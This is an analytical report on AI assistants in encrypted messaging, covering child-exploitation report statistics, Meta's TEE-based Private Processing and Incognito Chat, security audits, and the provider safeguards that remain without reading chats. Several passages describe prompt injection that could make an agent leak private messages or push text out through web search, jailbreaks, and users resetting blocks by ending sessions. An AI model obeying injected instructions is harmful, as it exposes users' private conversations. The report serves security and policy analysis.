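The longest series of official numbers comes from the CyberTipline, an American hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires companies to report suspected exploitation when they become aware of it, but not to look for it. The number of reports therefore depends on how hard companies look, and NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using it to measure how much abuse is taking place.

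Meta, by far the largest reporter to NCMEC's CyberTipline, began to make end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Total reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. The drop may not be due to encryption alone, because NCMEC also changed how it counts reports. From March 2024, Meta could bundle many reports about the same viral image into one.

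Souras (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer, told Congress in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* that the bundled reports covered 29.2 million incidents. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million of the drop, more than half, and the other 7 million is a real fall in what companies reported. Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for a change in the content that Meta reports. Souras called encryption the most probable cause.

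Fortune (2026) reports that Meta employees had calculated that encrypting Messenger would affect about 7.5 million reports, a figure that became public when New Mexico took the company to trial over child safety. An earlier internal estimate, from a February 2019 briefing, was higher. It found that encryption would have cut the previous year's reports from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, according to The Hans India's *Meta Pushed Messenger Encryption Despite Internal Child Safety Warnings, Court Documents Reveal*.

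Still, 6.9 million is not an exact measure of the effect. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less in 2024, for reasons NCMEC could not explain, so large falls can have causes other than Messenger's encryption. But Messenger was only partly encrypted for the first half of the year, so the 2024 figure may understate the loss over a full year. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) attributed much of the drop in total reports to bundling. That is correct for the 15.7 million drop in total reports, but it doesn't explain the 6.9 million, because NCMEC had already adjusted that figure for bundling.

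Meta's reports have since risen again, by its own count from 1.6 million for Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.6 million for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025. The rise doesn't mean that Meta can again see as much on Messenger as it used to, because Meta had also expanded its scanning on Instagram, which for a while sent police large numbers of duplicates, and the REPORT Act of 2024 had added the enticement and trafficking of children to what companies must report.

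Europe offers clearer evidence that these counts depend on whether platforms are allowed to scan messages. In December 2020, platforms lost their legal basis for voluntary scanning in the EU. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary law restored that basis, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The drop almost certainly reflects less scanning rather than a matching fall in abuse.

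Losing 6.9 million reports means losing far fewer than 6.9 million usable leads, though not necessarily none, and a single lead can end a child's abuse. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) distinguishes illegal incidents from those that companies detect, those they report and those that police can act on, and the last group can be much smaller than the rest. Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), about 75% of them required a warrant before his officers could open them, because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents first.

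### The growth in AI-related reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services, so the increase may not reflect a similar rise in misuse. Police could act on none of Amazon's reports, which lacked information about the content or the user. A representative told NCMEC that Amazon had designed its systems not to collect or keep that information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

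Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain, still six times the total for 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that more than 182,000 of them involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material. An earlier breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) has three categories that add up to the same number. About 145,000 reports concern people who used AI tools to alter abuse images without typing a prompt, and another 30,000 concern people who uploaded a file and typed one. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed the finished material. A further 133,000 reports mention AI but don't contain enough information to show how anyone used it.

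Many of these categories describe what people did with an AI tool, so they measure what happens on AI companies' servers better than what happens in messengers. NCMEC notes that offenders often share AI-made images on ordinary platforms, but platforms seldom identify them as AI-made. Even platforms that can see an image may be unable to tell that AI made it. According to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, the reports it referred to the United States in the second half of 2024 contained about 900 files that platforms had labelled as AI-made, and those it referred to Britain contained about 200.

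### How much misuse could go unseen?

Two kinds of misuse are well established. Organised fraudsters use AI to write and translate private messages, mostly to run familiar scams faster and in more languages. People also use AI tools to make sexual images of others without their consent, and these tools probably have millions of users. AI-made political and religious fakes also circulate on messaging apps in India, and fact-checkers are finding more of them. No source supports an estimate of the share of private messages, or of crimes planned in them, that involves AI.

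In cases of fraud and fake nudes, someone outside the scheme often eventually sees the material. But if four people use AI to plan a violent attack and discuss it only among themselves, none of them will donate the chat to researchers or forward it to a tip line. The CyberTipline doesn't cover plans for violent attacks. A joint investigation could begin with the AI developer, but only if the group had used a hosted model and its developer had noticed the planning.

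Larger surveys would not solve this. Suppose researchers picked 3,500 WhatsApp users at random, all of them donated all their chats, and none of the chats contained such a plan. The researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,170 users was involved in one. Among three billion users, more than two and a half million people could still be involved.

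## Can an AI work in an encrypted chat without its provider reading it?

Suppose Alice and Bob plan a holiday on WhatsApp, and Alice asks a chatbot to summarise their last hundred messages. An ordinary chatbot needs them in plaintext. Alice's phone has already decrypted them, so the chatbot sends copies over a new connection to the provider that runs the model. WhatsApp still can't read the chat, but the provider now has a hundred messages from it, many of them Bob's.

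AI assistants are already common in encrypted messaging. *AI Assistants*, by de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues, names WhatsApp, Apple and Samsung among the companies that have added them. Other assistants come from outside the messenger, and Shelton's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* describes a plug-in that connects ChatGPT's Mac app to a user's Apple Messages. People can also give an agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, access to an account on WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram. Telegram can already technically read ordinary chats on its service, so using an agent there adds a second company that can read them.

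The AI provider sees only the parts of an encrypted chat that someone shares with it. OpenAI could read both sides of the Cambodian scammers' conversations because the scammers pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT. An assistant built into a messenger makes this copying routine, and most of the people affected have done nothing wrong.

Bob has little say in this. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the question of whether people can protect a conversation when the other person turns on an assistant. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops people from using Meta AI in a chat, but it can't control what other programs on Alice's phone or computer read. Knodel and Fábrega observe that people tend to treat assistants as personal tools even though companies control access to the data, so Alice may not realise how much she is sharing.

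### When an assistant is compatible with encryption

Knodel and colleagues hold assistants to the strict guarantee of end-to-end encryption (E2EE), which protects even a summary of a message or a one-word label such as "holiday". Existing messaging apps don't always meet this standard. For example, some encrypted apps preview links by default, which requires a third party to process the link.

Knodel and Fábrega rule out using encrypted messages to train a shared model, because other users could extract messages it had memorised. Differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data, reduces this risk but protects messages less than E2EE does.

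Processing a message to answer a user's request can be acceptable. Knodel and colleagues want apps to do this on the user's device whenever possible. If a server must do it, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the system must use the content only to fulfil that user's requests. A messenger that lets a third party use the content by default should not advertise E2EE without qualification. Assistants should generally stay off until the user turns them on, and designers should consider the consent of everyone in a group.

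An ordinary hosted assistant fails this test because its provider can read the text, however carefully it guards it. Alice may still share her messages with whomever she likes, since the test applies to companies that build the sharing into a messenger. The researchers worry most that E2EE will stop being something people can assume and become an extra feature that apps give up for convenience. Alice exposes one conversation when she pastes a chat into ChatGPT, but a default setting in WhatsApp could affect three billion users.

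### Agents in the operating system

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, is more worried about agents that come with the phone or computer. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging* that she called them an "existential threat". To arrange a dinner, an agent might need to read the user's messages, check a calendar and open a booking site. Whittaker argues that a system with this much access makes encryption irrelevant to privacy, because it can read messages before the phone encrypts them or after it decrypts them. According to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, she has accused operating system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

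Whittaker is right that E2EE offers no defence against software with permission to read the screen. That was always true of spyware, but now the company that makes the operating system may install the software itself. How much leaves the device depends on where the model runs. An agent that works entirely on the phone doesn't need to send the chat to anybody, although it can still be dangerous if it has permission to act. Whittaker also warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An agent that obeyed them could leak private messages even if its maker didn't want them.

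Signal has begun to block this access. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that the app's November 2026 update for iPhones and Android phones by default limits what AI agents can read. Over the previous year, Google and Apple had both released features that can read the contents of apps, partly by analysing the screen. Signal had earlier introduced a similar default on Windows against Recall, a Microsoft feature that keeps snapshots of the screen. Signal pointed out that Microsoft already exempted private browser windows from Recall, and asked it to treat private messages with at least the same caution.

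An app has limited defenses against its operating system, which draws the screen and grants permissions. Signal's block therefore works only as long as Apple, Google and Microsoft respect it. Reuter (2026), in *Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen*, also considers the problem too fundamental for the update to fix. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants these companies to keep system-level AI out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. That would protect Alice from a setting she never noticed, but Bob would still depend on Alice's choice.

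### How confidential inference works

Cryptographers can make a server compute on data that stays encrypted, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls these techniques expensive and esoteric. Confidential inference is a more practical compromise, in which the model gets plaintext but runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the server's operator doesn't have. The operator can start the machine or switch it off, but the hardware should stop the operator from reading that memory.

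Meta developed Private Processing to summarise unread WhatsApp messages and suggest wording for new ones. Its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version, October 2026), describes what happens when a user asks for a summary.

Her phone first gets an anonymous credential, a token proving that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user. Meta issues the token in a blinded form, so it can later recognise the token as valid without knowing who received it. Each token works a limited number of times, which stops anyone from flooding the service.

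The phone then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, currently Fastly. Fastly can see Alice's internet address but can't read her request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, which checks the token and chooses a server. At this point Meta doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer Alice to a server it has tampered with. An attacker who wanted her messages in particular would have to compromise the whole system.

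Before sending any messages, the phone demands proof of what the server is running. This is remote attestation:

1. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE. Changing the software would change the fingerprint.
2. Alice's phone sends a random number. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that ties together the fingerprint, the public key and the random number.
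3. The phone checks the signature against an AMD key built into WhatsApp. It also checks the random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The phone checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the fingerprint in a public log and that Meta has not since revoked the software.

If a check fails, the phone sends nothing. The log is meant to expose cheating by Meta. Meta could write a version of the software that copied everyone's messages, but phones would not use it until its fingerprint appeared in the log. Researchers could then discover the copying by examining the corresponding programs, which Meta has promised to release to them.

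Once the checks succeed, the phone and the TEE agree on a temporary key that no other machine has. The phone encrypts the messages with this key and sends them. Inside the TEE, a coordinating program decrypts the messages and passes them to the language model. If the model runs in a separate TEE, the program first checks that TEE's software as the phone checked the first one's. The model runs on an NVIDIA graphics processor, which the TEE verifies as genuine before using it. Other models inside the TEE may moderate the content without anyone at Meta reading it.

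The TEE encrypts the summary and returns it to Alice's phone. By design, it never writes the messages to a disk, and it discards the model's working memory when the request ends. In a longer conversation, the phone therefore has to resend the whole history with every question. Engineers can't log in to a running TEE, and only approved kinds of log entry may leave it.

The design makes an exception for some features. After the system has chosen a server, the phone may send its request there directly instead of through Fastly. Meta may then see the user's internet address, though it still can't read the request. Meta relies on choosing servers at random and limiting retries to prevent anyone from directing a particular user to a particular machine.

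The other exception is web search. When a question needs recent information, the model sends a search query out of the TEE in plaintext, first to Meta's ordinary servers and then to an outside search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so at most 500 characters can leave per prompt through search. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but a query about a rare illness in a small town could still point to someone. Users can see the exact queries and can turn search off. They can also have WhatsApp produce a report of what it sent to Private Processing, along with the attestations.

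### Incognito Chat and similar services

Incognito Chat uses the same system for conversations with Meta AI. When Meta launched the feature in May 2026, it promised not to save the conversations and to make messages disappear by default, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes it as text-only, so users can't upload or generate images. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which would let users get private help from Meta AI with an existing WhatsApp conversation.

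Summarising a WhatsApp chat doesn't reduce what Meta can see, because Meta already couldn't read the chat. Incognito Chat does reduce it. Developers normally look for misuse in people's conversations with an AI, and Meta has chosen not to see the ones in Incognito Chat. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when the company itself can't see what users asked.

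Apple announced a similar system earlier, in 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple designs the server chips itself and publishes the server software for researchers to inspect. In December 2024, Knodel and colleagues knew of no other publicly announced scheme that could use AI on encrypted messages in this way. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. Marlinspike's chatbot, Confer, also runs its models in TEEs and publishes code for outsiders to compare with what the servers run.

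Apple makes its own chips, which gives it more control over the supply chain, but its users have to trust a single company for the hardware, the software and the service. Meta depends on AMD, NVIDIA, Fastly and Cloudflare. This gives an attacker more companies to target, but Meta would also need an outside company's help for some kinds of cheating.

Other AI developers are also exploring private inference. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on it (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). If they make it widely available, there could be many more conversations that they can't read.

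### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before launch. One of them, Trail of Bits, assigned six consultants, who did twelve engineer-weeks of work in February 2025. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that the system kept them afterwards. They also found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta then worked on repairs, which the consultants checked in April and May.

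| Result of the repairs | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity | For information only | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Several of the high-severity issues would have made the attestation misleading. For example, the TEE loaded some settings after the processor had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those settings to make the TEE run extra code, perhaps to copy every message, without changing the fingerprint. The signed report also didn't include a random number from the phone, so someone who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and keys and used them to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed both flaws.

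Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) states that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, because the full report lists two of the high-severity issues as only partly fixed.

An attestation proves that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, but not that the chip is in a Meta data centre. So someone who extracted a chip's secret key might be able to pass off another machine as a safe one. Meta now records its chips' certificates in Cloudflare's log and watches for unexpected changes. Hess and colleagues judged that this does not fully establish where the chips came from or whether anyone has tampered with them. Meta plans stronger checks.

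The other concerns what outsiders can verify. Ideally, researchers would read the source code, build the program themselves and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log. Meta's programs were not fully reproducible in this way, so researchers would have to take apart the finished program to be sure of what it does. This is much slower and makes a small piece of malicious code easier to miss.

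The NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its own review in the first half of 2025. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development. The most serious findings were that the server's controlling software could have given the TEE a network connection that might leak private data, and that an attacker could have kept using old TEE software with known flaws.

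Both firms also found a weakness in the anonymity. Meta had been supplying the public keys that phones use to encrypt their requests for the relay. By giving one person a unique key, it could have recognised that person's requests when they arrived. Phones now get these keys from Fastly.

The audits are good evidence that the design can work. The auditors had access to the source code and found serious mistakes, which suggests they looked hard. But neither firm tested physical attacks on the hardware or examined Fastly's and Cloudflare's own systems. Both studied message summaries in early 2025, more than a year before Incognito Chat. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that the code might change even before the summary feature launched.

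Web search is one addition that deserves a new review. Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider prompt injection a serious risk, largely because the worst result would be an incorrect summary. That was reasonable when the model could only write summaries, but a model that can search the web can also send text out of the TEE, and a malicious web page could try to influence what it sends next. Meta states in its white paper that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders. Yet a few pages later it describes sending queries to search engines and gives prompt injection as a reason to limit how many are sent. The limits should keep any leak small, but they don't rule one out.

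### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker could still target the processor itself, even if the software running on it had no flaws. Meta acknowledged when it introduced Private Processing in April 2025 that researchers had "repeatedly demonstrated the ability to bypass TEE guarantees". Some attacks use flaws in the chip's built-in software, which AMD can fix with an update. Others require physical access to the machine.

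Academic researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack, in October 2025. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from systems using Intel's and AMD's protection. With keys from an Intel machine, they could forge attestations, so a user's software would have accepted an unprotected server as a genuine TEE. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's technology was not meant to fully resist advanced physical attacks.

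For most cloud customers, a physical attack is unlikely because the data centre's owner has no interest in attacking them. Private Processing is supposed to keep messages secret even from Meta, but Meta owns the data centre, so its employees have the easiest access to the machines. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the AI on the user's own equipment.

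An attack from inside Meta would still be difficult. The insider would need to gain access to a server without leaving signs that colleagues might notice, and the anonymous routing would make it hard to intercept a particular person's messages. The routing gives less protection against an attacker who doesn't care whose messages they get, because one server handles many people's requests and the attacker could collect a lot of them.

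Trail of Bits is more optimistic than dkg. It attributes the problems its audit found to mistakes in implementation and deployment, not to a fundamental flaw in TEEs, and concludes that TEEs can support private AI if companies get hundreds of details right. This seems a fair conclusion about software, but it doesn't answer the objection about the owner of the building. To address that, Trail of Bits recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers and better records of where each processor has been.

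Defenders of TEEs can also point out that privacy-minded organisations already use them. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* gives the example of Signal, which uses them to find out which of a user's contacts have the app. But a failure of Signal's TEE might reveal only the numbers in a user's address book, because messages are encrypted separately, while a failure of Meta's could let an attacker read the messages people had sent to the AI.

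An incident from November 2026 is another reason not to treat the label "TEE" as proof of security. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and detected someone trying to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers. Miller reports that Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference, was apparently one of the three. This is only one company, and its disconnection doesn't establish that anyone broke a TEE, since the text could have leaked from a program that handled it before or after the TEE did. Moore's test is still useful because it checks whether secrets stay secret in practice, rather than checking only the design.

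In September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski argued for the EFF that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict despite TEEs. They were less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device, which both dkg and Knodel and colleagues prefer. Users then don't have to trust a data centre, although they must still trust the phone's operating system. Most phones can run a model that summarises a chat, but nothing close to the best hosted models, and many people would rather have the better answer.

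### What users have to trust

With ordinary E2EE, Alice has to trust Bob, both of their phones and the app on each phone. The companies that carry the message can't read it, even if they are dishonest. If Alice sends the same message to Private Processing, its protection also depends on several other companies.

| Company | Role in an ordinary WhatsApp message | Extra trust needed for Private Processing |
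|---|---|---|
| Meta | Makes the app and carries the ciphertext | Must keep malicious code out of the TEE, guard its signing keys and protect the servers from tampering |
| AMD and NVIDIA | None on the server side | Must make chips that keep secrets and attest honestly |
| Fastly | None | Must not help Meta match requests to users |
| Cloudflare | None | Must not secretly approve software for Meta |

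Bakos Lang and colleagues state most of these assumptions openly. They add that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so they are mainly deterred from colluding by the damage to their reputations if anyone found out. That risk matters to companies that sell security, but it is a weaker safeguard than a mathematical guarantee. Meta does not include collusion with its hardware suppliers among the attacks that the system should withstand.

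Researchers can check Cloudflare's public log, but they also have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Meta describes it as a simple log kept by a third party. In a stronger design, entries would be mathematically linked so that outsiders could detect a changed or missing one. When Hess and colleagues raised this, Meta replied that an attacker would need two companies to cooperate and that future versions would allow cryptographic checks. Meta also keeps the models and their standing instructions private, though it records their fingerprints.

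Whether this is good enough depends on what the user would otherwise do. Private Processing is a large improvement for someone who would have pasted the chat into an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can read the text and may keep it for weeks or longer. But if the user would never have shown the chat to an AI, it adds a risk that E2EE did not have. Both can be true of the same person, who might ask any chatbot about a rash but would never show one a group of dissidents' messages. Meta describes Private Processing as a way to raise privacy where E2EE isn't possible and the phone isn't powerful enough, which is more modest than the claim that "no one, not even Meta" can read the conversation.

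## What can a provider still prevent when it cannot read the chat?

The provider of an ordinary chatbot can stop the model from answering a harmful question. Its staff can also read the conversation, then close the user's account or call the police. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat runs Meta AI inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which Meta says it cannot look into, so Meta keeps most of its control over the answers but gives up most of its ability to act against users.

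| Safety function | Ordinary hosted chatbot | Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses a harmful request | Yes | Yes |
| Classifiers check the conversation | Yes, and the provider sees the results | Yes, but Meta does not see the results |
| Model suggests crisis help | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot stops answering a persistent user | Yes | Yes, at least within one conversation |
| Staff read a suspicious conversation | Yes | Only if the user reports it |
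| Provider bans a user or tells the police | Yes | Only if the user reports the conversation |
| Provider learns from new kinds of abuse | From stored conversations | From user reports and other services |

### Checks inside the TEE

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, by Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire, describes two mechanisms that can stop Incognito Chat from telling a user how to build a bomb. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, and a classifier running alongside it can trigger a refusal even if the model would have answered. Both work on the plaintext inside the TEE. The user's phone receives an encrypted refusal, and Meta never sees the question, the classifier's output or the reply.

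Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, described a similar sequence at the launch (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). He said the chatbot first tries to steer the user towards helpful information, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops interacting.

Meta's white paper on the system confirms some of this. Meta states that some models "may classify their inputs", and the TEE loads thresholds for "integrity checks" and an "integrity database". "Integrity" is Meta's usual term for enforcing its content rules. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that classifiers run inside the TEE, but Meta does not name them or list the harms they cover.

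Christakis and Swire are more specific. They name Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content, Llama Code Shield, which looks for insecure code, and CyberSec Eval 2, which assesses how readily a model helps with cyberattacks. However, they cite a general Meta page about Llama 3, and Incognito Chat launched with a newer model, Muse Spark. CyberSec Eval 2 is also a set of tests for models, not a filter for live conversations. Meta may use newer versions of some of these tools in Incognito Chat, but that page isn't evidence that it does.

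Meta has tried to hide the classifiers' results from its own staff. If a harmful question led to an extra exchange with a classifier, an employee watching the network might be able to tell which conversations had been flagged without reading them. Meta says its design hides even the size of this traffic. Text logs can leave the TEE only if they match patterns Meta approved in advance. The filter is part of the software that users' phones check, so Meta couldn't change it to record refusals without changing the software's fingerprint.

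Classifiers inside a TEE make the same mistakes as classifiers anywhere else. Christakis and Swire mention ambiguous requests, new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its rules), fiction that conceals a real intention, and harmful requests that a user builds up over many messages. A classifier could still catch a gradual build-up within one conversation, because the phone resends the whole history with every question, but it has no earlier conversations to compare with. A reviewer at an ordinary provider can discover a mistake days later by looking at the account, whereas the TEE has to catch the problem during the conversation.

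Incognito Chat handles only text, which prevents a large category of misuse. It can't generate fake nudes or images of child abuse, which Meta would be unable to see or report. Restricting what a private chatbot can do is a crude safeguard, but it doesn't require anyone to read the conversations.

### Crisis help

The model can direct a suicidal user to a helpline without telling Meta. Some people may be more willing to mention suicidal thoughts if they believe no one else will read the chat. But if the user ignores the suggestion, nobody at Meta can follow up.

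Meta offers more help outside WhatsApp. In July 2026, it announced that parents who use its supervision tools could receive an alert if their teenager's conversations with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) lists Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon as covered, but not WhatsApp. Meta's new tools for teenagers also include emergency response features, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

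To send such an alert, Incognito Chat would have to connect a classifier's result with a particular teenager. It could perhaps do so without informing Meta, if the TEE sent a warning only to the teenager's phone and the phone passed it on to a parent. Meta's white paper describes no such feature. The alert would also mean that the chat was no longer private from the parent, who might be the person the teenager most wants to keep it from.

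### Why it is hard to stop repeat offenders

To ban someone for misusing a chatbot, a provider has to know that the person broke the rules, keep a record of it and connect the record to an account. Incognito Chat makes each of these difficult. The classifiers' results stay inside the TEE, which deletes the conversation after answering. The phone uses an anonymous token to prove that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user, so Meta can't tell which user sent the request.

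There are good privacy reasons for these protections. A list of refused questions would be among the most sensitive records a company could hold, and it would include many people who had asked about violence or drugs for innocent reasons. If Meta could link requests to accounts, a dishonest employee could pick out a particular person's conversations. But the protections also prevent Meta from recognizing a user who has previously tried to get help with an attack.

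This also limits temporary blocks. Christakis and Swire write that a system can block users who repeatedly try to get around its safeguards, and can do so entirely within the TEE. That is plausible during a single conversation, since the resent history includes the earlier attempts. However, as TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) explains, a user can end the session by locking the phone or closing the app, and the chatbot then loses the earlier attempts. A longer block would need a record somewhere else. WhatsApp could keep one on the phone, but Meta's white paper doesn't mention this.

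Meta still has some control over who can use the service and how much. It limits the use of each anonymous token, which restricts how many requests anyone can make, whatever they ask. Meta could presumably also refuse tokens to a WhatsApp account it had banned for another reason, such as sending scam messages. A user could therefore lose access to Incognito Chat for misconduct elsewhere on WhatsApp, but not for what they wrote in Incognito Chat, unless they reported it.

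### Reports and referrals

Meta's reviewers can read a conversation only if the user chooses to send it to them. Christakis and Swire compare this with reporting an ordinary WhatsApp message. But in a chat between people, the recipient of a threat or a fraudulent offer has a reason to report it. The only person in an Incognito Chat is the user, who is unlikely to report his own plans for a crime.

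User reports are more useful when the chatbot is at fault, for example when it gives someone dangerous medical advice. Even then, the user may have to report the messages quickly, before they disappear.

Without human review, a provider cannot refer users to the police. If the woman in Florida had made her alleged threats against the sheriff's office in a chat the provider could not read, the model might have urged her to get help, but no reviewer would have seen the threats and alerted the police. That would have been a serious failure if she was planning an attack, but it would have spared her an arrest if she was using the AI as a diary, as she later said.

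Christakis and Swire expect police to cite Tumbler Ridge and an April 2026 case in Strasbourg as evidence that they need referrals from AI companies. They reply that investigators have a wealth of other evidence, including location records, social connections and cloud backups. This is a good answer when the police already have a suspect, but it is less convincing when nobody suspects the person yet, because a referral may be what makes the police look at those records.

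### Learning from abuse it cannot see

Providers usually improve their safeguards by studying conversations in which the safeguards failed. Meta can't do this with Incognito Chat, because the TEE keeps no conversations. Christakis and Swire suggest that Meta will rely on conversations that users report and on other training data, including public web pages, licensed material and text written by other models. More speculatively, they mention federated learning, in which users' devices do some of the training and the company receives only combined results.

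Meta can also study how people misuse the ordinary versions of Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook, and use what it learns to update the classifiers in the TEE. Installing an update should be easy, since Meta releases new versions of the TEE's basic software every week and updates its models as needed. Knowing what the update should contain is harder, because people who want to misuse AI may prefer the private version, and the conversations Meta can read would then be a poor guide to what they are trying.

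Even a simple count of refusals would help. If refusals about a particular danger doubled in a week, Meta would know to investigate, although it wouldn't know what anyone had asked. The TEE already exports some counts, which Meta considers safe because they contain no user data. A total covering millions of conversations would reveal little about any one of them. But on a server with little traffic, a rise from six to seven might reveal that the latest request had been refused. Meta doesn't say whether it counts refusals.

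### "No knowledge, no liability"

Christakis and Swire also think private AI chats could change who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. Much of the recent litigation against chatbot companies concerns what they knew or should have known about a danger. Christakis and Swire cite the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI, and two cases about the suicides of minors. The Raine family's case is against OpenAI, and the other, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, settled in January 2026.

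These cases give companies a reason to monitor their users less, because closer monitoring gives a future plaintiff more evidence that the company knew about a threat. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the fact that OpenAI's software flagged the account and its staff then reviewed it. If OpenAI had been unable to read the conversations, it would have had no decision to defend. Lawsuits about ignored warnings might lead one company to call the police more readily and another to stop collecting the warnings. Christakis and Swire summarise the second possibility as "no knowledge, no liability".

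A chatbot company might be liable for a danger it should have foreseen even if it cannot read its users' chats, just as a carmaker can be liable for defective brakes without knowing who will drive the car. Christakis and Swire accept that plaintiffs could apparently still make this argument. They conclude that accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company trains the model to refuse requests and decides how sensitive its classifiers should be.

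The argument could be stronger against an AI company than against an ordinary encrypted messenger, because Meta AI's answers come from Meta's own product, while WhatsApp carries messages that other people write. A plaintiff could ask how the model had performed in tests before release, or whether employees had warned that its safeguards were too weak. Encrypting users' conversations doesn't hide records of those tests and warnings. In New Mexico's case against Meta, for instance, the public learned how many child-safety reports employees had expected Messenger's encryption to affect. An estimate like that can show that a company understood a risk, even if it knew nothing about a particular victim.

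Proving what happened in one conversation would be much harder. A court can order an ordinary chatbot provider to produce its stored logs, but Meta has no readable copy of an Incognito Chat. Unless the user saved the messages, a bereaved family might be unable to show what the model said, or that a better classifier would have stopped it. A company could still be liable for a badly designed private chatbot, but some of the people the chatbot harmed would lack the evidence to win.

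Moving accountability to the design stage also requires that outsiders can examine the design. Meta shares the TEE's programs with researchers but not its models, so researchers can more easily check whether Meta is copying conversations than how well its safeguards work. They can enter test questions like any other user, which will reveal some failures but not how Meta set the thresholds or what it knew about their weaknesses.

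In principle, Cloudflare's public log should at least show when Meta changes those thresholds, because it records their fingerprints. But TechRepublic reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log in May 2026, ten had not been set up and the other 30 were still at their starting number, which each new entry is supposed to raise. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could use the log to check the system at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

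### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI has proposed encrypted chats that would still allow human review in serious cases. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but he gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* noted that this would be difficult because OpenAI is itself one end of the conversation, and because features such as long-term memory need access to users' data.

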